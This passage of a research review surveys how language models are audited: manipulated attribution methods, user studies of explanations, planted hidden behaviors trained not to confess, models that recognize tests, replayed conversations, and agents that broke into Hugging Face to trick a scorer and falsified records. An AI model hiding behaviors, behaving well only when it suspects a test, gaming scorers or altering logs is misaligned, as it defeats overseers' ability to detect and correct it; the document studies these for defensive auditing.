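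The choice of method leaves just as much room for manipulation. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try attribution methods until one supports the claim they want. Methods from different families mostly disagree, so there is often a choice of results. If each of four unrelated methods had a 20% chance of leaving an incriminating document off its list, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Nobody would have to change a score, so an auditor who repeated the calculation with the chosen method would get the same answer.

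### A model that recognizes the test

A model doesn't control which documents it learned from or which conversations the investigator reads, but its responses are the evidence in any test that uses synthesized inputs. If it recognizes an invented scenario as a test, it may behave well there and badly elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built a simple version of this, a circuit that separates synthetic inputs from real ones and treats them differently. A language model might learn to make such a distinction during training without anyone intending it.

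An assistant that suspects it is being tested might behave more cautiously than it otherwise would. For example, if Petri generates a widow who explains her insurance payment a little too neatly, the assistant might suspect a test and tell her to keep the money in a savings account. Past conversations largely avoid this problem because they show what the assistant did when a real customer's money was at stake. An edited version of a real customer's message is probably harder to recognize as a test than a scenario written from scratch.

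### Defenses

The table compares what each party can do. A dash means that none of the studies above tested the combination.

| Explanation | Developer | Data supplier | Model | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Can promote chosen examples in linear classifiers (Yadav and colleagues) | Can inflate its share in small image and text models (Wang and colleagues) | No control | Retrain on the same data |
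| Prototypes | Can store irrelevant cases or hide a trigger in image classifiers (Baniecki and Biecek) | – | No control | View whole source images and edit inputs |
| Real examples that activate a unit | Can replace them in image classifiers (Nanfack and colleagues) | – | No control | Compare with optimized inputs |
| Past episodes | Can select flattering ones | – | Controls its behavior in use | Let the auditor draw at random |
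| Counterfactual inputs | Can hide easier changes from a search (Slack and colleagues) | – | May recognize an artificial edit | Search from several random starts |
| Optimized inputs | Can make them show something else in image models (Geirhos and colleagues; Bareeva and colleagues) | – | No control | Compare with real examples |
| Invented scenarios | Can select flattering ones | – | May recognize a test | Start from real conversations |

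If the auditor and the developer agree on a procedure in advance, the developer can't choose the method after seeing the results. But a developer that knows the procedure can train the model to pass it, which is how the attacks on influence scores, counterfactual searches and visualizations work. Slack and colleagues expect that audit methods will often be public, noting that the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes its standard tests. The auditor could publish the method but keep the test examples and random starting points secret until the developer has handed over the final weights. This would have weakened Yadav and colleagues' attack. When they calculated influence with test images the attacker hadn't seen, the promoted examples tended to slip from first place, though many stayed near the top.

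The auditor can require the developer to commit to one dataset, to prevent it from swapping in another later. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single document. Anyone who gets access to the data can then check it against the code. But the fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on this dataset and nothing else. It also wouldn't have stopped Yadav and colleagues' attack, which leaves the data unchanged.

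Yadav and colleagues therefore suggest cryptographic proofs that the developer trained the model honestly, which need not reveal the data. They also suggest checking whether the weights are at a minimum of the loss, as the influence formula assumes. This check would detect the scaled classifiers, but most honestly trained language models would also fail it.

The most direct defense is for an independent auditor to rerun the analysis behind an explanation, and the work this takes depends on the kind of explanation. She can test an edited prompt in minutes and add her own edits in case the developer chose its edits selectively. To check influence scores, she would have to train a model on the committed data and recalculate the scores. Even then, a modest difference might be due to chance in training, so only a large change in the ranking would suggest manipulation.

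Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that an explanation hasn't been manipulated. Wang and colleagues' query-only attack worked against influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the data. If all three put a supplier's documents near the top, it may be because they all rank outliers too highly. Disagreement between methods from different families isn't a sign of tampering either, since Schoenegger and Roth found it in models that nobody had manipulated. Comparing methods is more useful when they should clearly give the same answer. For the rifle feature, the optimized image shows a penguin and the real images show rifles, so at least one explanation must be wrong.

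## Do examples help people predict a model and spot its errors?

An explanation can be accurate and free of tampering and still teach its reader nothing about the model. Researchers test for this by showing people some explanations and then asking them to predict what the model will do with a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model "simulatable" when a person can make such predictions correctly. In a related test, people see the model's answer and judge whether it is right. For the savings assistant, the investigator could show volunteers twenty past conversations and have them predict which of twenty new customers it will tell to borrow and invest. She would also need a control group that hasn't seen the conversations, because some people would guess well without them.

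Many studies instead ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals, and their satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether they believed the changes would work. The 167 participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also rated explanations, for instance on how satisfying they were.

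Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict the behavior of models that classify text and tables, and found clear benefits in very few cases. In one of those cases, a method based on prototypes helped people predict the model's answer to a changed version of an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped them.

### Real images and optimized images

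*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared how well real and synthesized images teach people what a unit in an image classifier responds to. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little. The images were either real photographs or feature visualizations, which a program had optimized for that unit. Participants then saw two new photographs and had to choose which one would activate the unit strongly.

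The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% of the time after seeing optimized images. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average, and more confident, with real photographs than with optimized images. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 91% against 72%. When people saw only one example, accuracy fell to 73% with a real photograph and 64% with an optimized image. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

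Real photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a model treats natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that they paired test images from the two extremes, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that hardly activated it at all. They did this to measure the best performance people could reach, and people would probably do worse on more typical pairs.

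The main argument for optimized images is that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who understands this should pick the copy with the eyes visible.

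Five groups of 50 online participants took the test. The group that saw optimized images chose correctly 67% of the time, and the groups that saw real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important part did about equally well. The group that saw no examples was still correct 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have been correct 63% of the time. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

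The two tasks probably require different knowledge. If nine photographs all show dogs, a person can pass Borowski and colleagues' test by choosing the new photograph with a dog in it. In the later test, both copies show the same dog, so the person has to know which part of the dog matters. Real photographs no longer had an advantage in that test, and neither did optimized images. Both studies used the same network and optimization method, so other methods might do better. Still, a good way to find out what a unit responds to is to start with real examples, then cover or edit parts of them and run the model again.

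### Judging whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether examples help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Their 320 online participants saw an image, the classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw the three most similar training images with that label. Others saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier. One heatmap, used as a control, marked the most prominent object regardless of the classifier. The table gives the participants' average accuracy on images of all kinds and on a harder set of only dog breeds.

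| Explanation | All kinds of pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

Similar training images worked best for the general pictures. In one case, the classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the three training images showed lorikeets with blue and orange markings that the bird in the picture didn't have. A heatmap would only have highlighted the bird. Eleven machine learning researchers took the same test. The six who saw training images also did better, scoring 76.7% compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps, though these groups are very small.

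With dog breeds, the training images made people less accurate. Few people can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so photographs of the wrong breed seemed to confirm the classifier's label. The drop in accuracy came from adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, people who saw training images were right 82.9% of the time. They did better than any other group, and better than a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence (81.1%).

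The percentages in the table also look better than they are. Two thirds of the images had wrong labels, including the third that were adversarial. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more than any group achieved on dogs.

The training images all came from the class the classifier had chosen, so people saw only cases that supported its answer. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) propose showing users influential training examples that pushed the model toward its answer and others that pushed it away when a prediction is ambiguous, such as whether a message is spam. With the dogs, a few photographs of the correct breed might have given people a reason to doubt the classifier's label.

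### Prototypes and misplaced confidence

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran similar tests on ProtoPNet, the prototype network that classifies birds. Fifty people saw the network's matches for one prediction at a time and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. People believed more of the wrong predictions with each of the three other methods in the study, including 67.2% with GradCAM heatmaps.

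Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without seeing explanations, so the study can't show how much the prototypes themselves increased people's trust.

In a second test, people saw four predictions for the same bird, each with an explanation but no species name, and picked the one they thought was correct. When the classifier had been right, people picked correctly 54.5% of the time with prototypes and 71.2% with GradCAM heatmaps, compared with 25% for guessing. Heatmaps beat examples here, unlike in Nguyen and colleagues' study. When the classifier had been wrong, people with GradCAM heatmaps did no better than guessing, and Kim and colleagues did not test prototypes in that case.

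Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores (−0.25 and −0.52 in the two tests). For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding, from altered images, that the network and a person can disagree about which parts are alike.

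*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale. It adds that Kim and colleagues hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and showed each species' prototypes separately, which is not how such models reach a decision. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. A developer showing prototypes to the public would face the same difficulty.

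People still wanted the explanations. Averaged over all the methods, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. But they rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning their scores.

Similarity scores may match people's judgments more closely for music. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) searched 5 million audio clips from a music generator's training data for those most similar to a given piece, and checked the results with a listening study. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), similarity rankings of this kind largely match listeners' judgments. But the scores don't come from the generator, so the match doesn't show that the generator treats the clips as similar, let alone that any of them influenced its output.

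### Counterfactuals that feel helpful

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to generate counterfactuals, usually on the grounds that people will find them useful, but few have checked whether people do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21% of which included any test with users.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 127 people learned about a simulated app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. They guessed its decision in a series of cases and then saw the right answer. One group also saw counterfactuals, such as that Mary, who weighed 75 kilograms, would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80. Another saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A control group saw only a description of the outcome. Everyone then predicted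 the app's decisions in new cases without help. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted better than the control group. They predicted no better than people who had seen causal explanations, but they were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found the same mismatch. Their 177 participants rated 16 explanations and then predicted an app's decisions in 16 new cases. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but the groups given each type predicted equally well. Accuracy averaged 66% for an app about alcohol and 56% for an app about chemical safety, which used the same cases with unfamiliar labels. Guessing would give 50%. The equal scores are not very surprising, since both explanations in a pair named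 the same feature. Reading that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more adds little to reading that she was under it because she drank few units.

Counterfactuals did have an advantage in Celar and Byrne's second experiment, where people imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. People who had seen counterfactuals made decisions that matched the app's more often, but only when the app's answer was "under the limit" or "safe". Causal explanations worked better for the dangerous cases. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is most effective when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk on an empty stomach." If so, the savings assistant's users might learn more from an edited prompt that turns good advice into reckless advice than from one that does the reverse.

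Explanations can also be dangerous when they make people feel they understand a system better than they do. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the app's decision with an alternative believed they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its decisions. People who saw contrasting examples didn't predict better either. Both groups tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

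*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) reports that counterfactuals can also change people's minds. Participants chose between two disease programs that would save the same number of lives on average, and an AI system then recommended the one they hadn't chosen. Between a fifth and a quarter of those who had made the usual choice switched. When the system added that past outcomes would have been worse with the program they preferred, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect. These experiments measured persuasion, so they don't show whether people would resist a counterfactual that supported bad advice.

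### What carries over to misaligned language models

Most of these studies concern image classifiers or simple apps that make ordinary mistakes. Each image or case has a right answer, while good or bad advice to a saver can take many forms. The people who saw Polyjuice's edits were studying a language model, but they predicted only which of two fixed labels it would choose. Mayne and colleagues studied modern language models, but other language models made the predictions, and the explanations were mostly stated reasons rather than examples.

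Two of the results come closer to misalignment. In the adversarial dog pictures, somebody deliberately caused the error, and examples made people more likely to accept it. Celar and Byrne also tested apps whose decisions were always wrong. This time people predicted the alcohol app less accurately than the chemical one, probably because they relied on what they knew about alcohol rather than on the decisions they had just seen. Someone who knows what sensible financial advice sounds like might likewise expect it from the savings assistant, even after reading conversations in which it gave the opposite.

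A test designed to catch misbehavior would also need a measure of success other than overall accuracy. Suppose the assistant gives reckless advice in 5% of conversations. A volunteer who always predicts sound advice is right 95% of the time but never catches a problem. A volunteer who has studied examples might correctly predict 80% of the reckless answers but wrongly expect recklessness in 10% of the sound ones. She would be right only 89.5% of the time, but she would be more useful to the developer because she catches most of the reckless answers.

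## Finding misbehavior that nobody has yet described

The investigator in the savings case began with a bad answer that a customer had complained about. Without that complaint, she would have had no answer to trace back to the training data or to change by editing the prompt.

A developer about to release a new model can't ask which documents taught the model to gamble with people's savings if the developer doesn't know that it does so. To find out, the developer could put the model in invented situations, study what models do in real ones, or read the training data and try to predict its effects.

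### Searching for planted behaviors

It is hard to measure how well invented situations reveal unknown problems, because nobody knows what an auditor has missed. Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by planting the problems themselves. In February 2026 they released AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

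Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They then trained the models not to confess. They trained half of them only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behavior, and also penalized the other half for confessing.

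Their investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues a text, with many varied prompts | **58.0%** |
| Model writes the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
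| Model starts its reply with chosen words, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the investigator writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a second model writes the prompts. Without that help, the investigator used the same techniques poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue a text, it never did.

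One case suggests why these tools work. The investigator rarely discovered through chat alone that a model flattered Anthropic's researchers. When such a model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented messages resembled the conversations in the model's training data, so they gave the investigator a hint about data it couldn't see.

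Continuing a text probably works in a similar way, since it was most successful on the models that had learned from documents, where it led to the right answer in more than 80% of runs. Narrow fine-tuning like AuditBench's tends to leave clear traces, so the method might work less well on a model whose misbehavior has many sources.

The investigator succeeded least often with models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate with them was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training produces models most like future ones that hide something, so the higher averages for the other models may be too optimistic.

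Petri's conversations lowered the overall success rate slightly but helped with some behaviors. With them, the investigator identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 by chat alone to 37 with the conversations. The examples narrowed the search. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as those without them, and half of these runs went on to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

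Investigators can also draw the wrong conclusion from examples that show the relevant behavior. Some models become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

All the behaviors in AuditBench were planted, so it can't show how often an auditor would find problems that arise by accident. The comparison also didn't include searching the training data. In the models that learned from conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant the behavior displayed it, so an investigator with access to them might have found it by reading a few dozen.

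Automated searches find behavior that nobody planted. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used them to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior. They say such behaviors have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after widespread use.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release on conversations that users had with its predecessor. The researchers remove identifying details, pick user messages at random, and keep the conversation up to and including each one. The new model then writes the next response. For example, if a saver asked last year's assistant about his emergency fund, the developer could see how this year's assistant would answer him.

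An automated auditor reads the new responses and looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed. For each kind already listed, an LLM judge measures how often it occurs, which gives a forecast of its rate after release. The same judges measure the real rate after release, so the developer can check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of prohibited content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

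Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, estimates from the replayed conversations were compared with the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model. The replay estimates were closer for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

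Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that this method can discover something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. They later audited replayed conversations for GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it involves only one, fairly common behavior that they already knew about.

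Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its actions depend on files and servers that may have changed since. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. The simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time and results from similar actions. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

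Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave under realistic conditions. These outsiders don't have the logs, but one substitute is WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed OpenAI's recent conversations.

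### Whether the model takes it for a test

Real conversations are also less likely to look like tests. This matters because, according to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behavior, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the record came from real use or an evaluation. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests.

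These numbers overstate how suspicious the model is while it works. The question prompted it to look for signs of a test, and it often relied on obvious ones, such as exam-style questions. Some of the tests were ordinary math and coding problems that nobody had tried to disguise. The results therefore don't show how often a model would recognize that a realistic customer was invented.

The model's written reasoning during the tests is more informative. In tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's intentions, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time. In tests that tempted it to cheat on tasks, the rate was 1.2%. It was only 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones. These figures wouldn't include any cases where the model recognized a test without writing about it.

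### Reading what models have already done

After release, the developer can read the new model's own conversations. OpenAI has AI judges review millions of them, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. OpenAI found that its models are about twice as likely to break its written rules for their behavior in conversations where the user's mood gets worse. A developer can therefore look for worsening moods without knowing what kind of misbehavior to expect. But this can miss problems the user hasn't noticed. The saver might have thanked the assistant for its bold advice and stayed cheerful until he lost the money. OpenAI's judges did find some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed.

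Reading records can also correct a mistaken guess about motive. In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organization Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to steal the answers, as one might assume. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A list of their actions without the reasoning would not have made this clear.

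The records were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI readers, which often made mistakes. These readers ran on one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they gave a misleading account. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though every case that METR found was a small and obvious experiment. Even records of real episodes can therefore be unreliable evidence when the agents can alter them or similar models interpret them.

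### Screening training data

Some problems might be detectable before the model has done anything. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. To score a training example, a program compares the response y in the training data with the response y′ that the model currently gives to the same prompt x:

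score = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the activations and v is the direction of the trait. Multiplying a by v measures how strongly the activations point toward the trait. A high score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does, so training on it will probably push the model toward the trait.

For example, v could be (0.6, 0.8) for recklessness, and a reckless answer in the training data could have activations of (2, 3), so its dot product with v is 3.6. If the model's own answer is cautious, with activations of (1, 1), its dot product is 1.4, and the score is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2. If the model already gives a reckless answer, with activations of (2, 2.9), the score is only 0.08, because the model has little left to learn from the example.

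*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score roughly approximates an influence function that estimates an example's effect on a trait instead of on a particular answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. A simpler version that skips the model's own response took 57 seconds, but it would give the reckless answer 3.6 in both cases above. Neither version requires the developer to fine-tune the model first.

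To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Retraining the models without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the misbehavior, and training on only the highest-scoring examples made the misbehavior worse. With the insecure code, models trained on the full dataset scored about 1% for "evil" behavior, while models trained on a selected 10% to 20% of it scored around 10%.

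They also tried the simpler version on a real collection of conversations used to train assistants. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that this version rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and behaved less harmfully. However, Kowal and colleagues found that the fast methods become less accurate when the training data is very different from the situations being studied. That is a serious weakness for discovery, because developers are most likely to be surprised when training on one subject changes behavior in an unrelated one, such as when wrong advice about cars teaches a model to suggest robbing a bank.

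Someone also has to choose the traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used directions for eight traits, including evil, callousness and overconfidence, to compare two ways of training a model on false facts. Only sycophancy distinguished the two datasets for every fact, and even that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. The paper points out that a detector built from chosen traits can't flag data whose harmful effect nobody has anticipated.

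A person can read training data without a list of traits to look for, but harmful data can look ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. To study the problem, they used programs to build a collection of 6,575 small datasets that look normal but each cause one of eight behaviors. The examples in one dataset are everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet a model trained on them responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

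Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose which of the eight behaviors each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviors. Always choosing resistance to being shut down would have beaten the researchers, since 67% of the datasets made models more likely to do that. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. When only the behavior that the programs had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

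An AI reader can also make predictions without a list of behaviors. Claude Opus 4.8 had four guesses for every dataset in the collection, and at least one matched the intended behavior in 81% of cases. This suggests that developers should have AI models read their training data as well as score it for known traits. These datasets were designed to have effects that are hard to predict, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. But real training sets are much larger than these, which had about 150 examples each, and an effect may come from a combination of sources.

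### Gaps in coverage

A random sample of conversations mostly reveals common problems. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. If the developer replays one million, the chance of seeing even one case is about 10%. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a new ability. If the savings assistant could previously only give advice and can now move money between accounts, its old logs contain no examples of transfers.

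Invented scenarios can fill both gaps, but only for situations their author can imagine. OpenAI considers conventional tests better than replayed conversations for risks that are severe but rare. Data screening doesn't depend on how often a situation comes up, since it examines what the model will learn, but it usually requires a list of traits to look for. A list may not always be necessary. Kowal and colleagues report that a related method, which required no prior knowledge of a hidden trigger, found training examples that planted it.

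A developer can use the results of one method to direct another. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehavior is likely and then correcting the estimate. Suppose 1% of all conversations are about savings, and the assistant gives reckless advice in 0.05% of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no cases, since the expected number is 0.5. If the developer instead replayed 100,000 conversations about savings, it would expect to find 50. Multiplying that rate by 1% would give the correct overall rate, one case in 200,000 conversations. The developer would first need a reason to look at savings, such as a high score for recklessness in the training data or one alarming answer to an invented customer.

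## Finding the training cause of misbehavior already seen

Once a developer knows what its model does wrong, it can look for the cause in training. In April 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of its search for why its models had begun to mention goblins, a harmless misbehavior.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of its models' habit of mentioning goblins to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked ChatGPT's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the check. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming, but the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 and OpenAI investigated again.

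ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully, which partly explained the difference. But goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them.

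OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. For example, if a grader gives a task's two rollouts with goblins an average score of 0.8 and the other six an average of 0.6, it seems to reward goblins or something that comes with them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. A reward unaffected by creatures would do so in about half.

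The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why users with other settings also saw goblins. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Some rollouts also become data for supervised fine-tuning, which could spread a habit further. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

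OpenAI does not mention influence functions in its account. The investigators counted words, compared real rollouts and searched text. They could do this because the habit had a distinctive vocabulary and OpenAI had both the rollouts and their scores. The investigator in the savings case has no single word to search for, but she could have an LLM judge label each rollout as reckless or sound, then compare the two groups' scores in the same way.

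The evidence is weaker on how much each step contributed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it doesn't report retraining a model with only one of these changes at a time. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, which fits the idea that the habit had spread.

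OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop, in which fine-tuning on rollouts that contain goblins makes the next rollouts contain more of them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by fine-tuning a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly faded or stayed constant. The fine-tuning data may therefore have carried the goblins from one model to the next, while the reward made them more frequent.

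### When researchers plant the cause

Attribution methods have had their clearest successes in experiments where researchers added the bad data themselves. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked the model 44 questions, most of them on other subjects, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. When they removed the most influential 20% of the examples and retrained, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed it, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

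The increase is surprising because the removed examples were also bad advice. They probably diluted the effect of the others, but they were still harmful, since a model trained only on low-influence examples also became misaligned.

A drop of five percentage points is small for removing a fifth of the data, partly because a small share of the data is enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. An investigator who deleted 90% of the bad examples would still leave about 600, twice as many.

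Even so, the scores were informative. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into tenths and trained separate models on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points. Reading the examples was less informative. Removing those that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful made no significant difference. An LLM judge found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these qualities had less effect than selecting it by influence.

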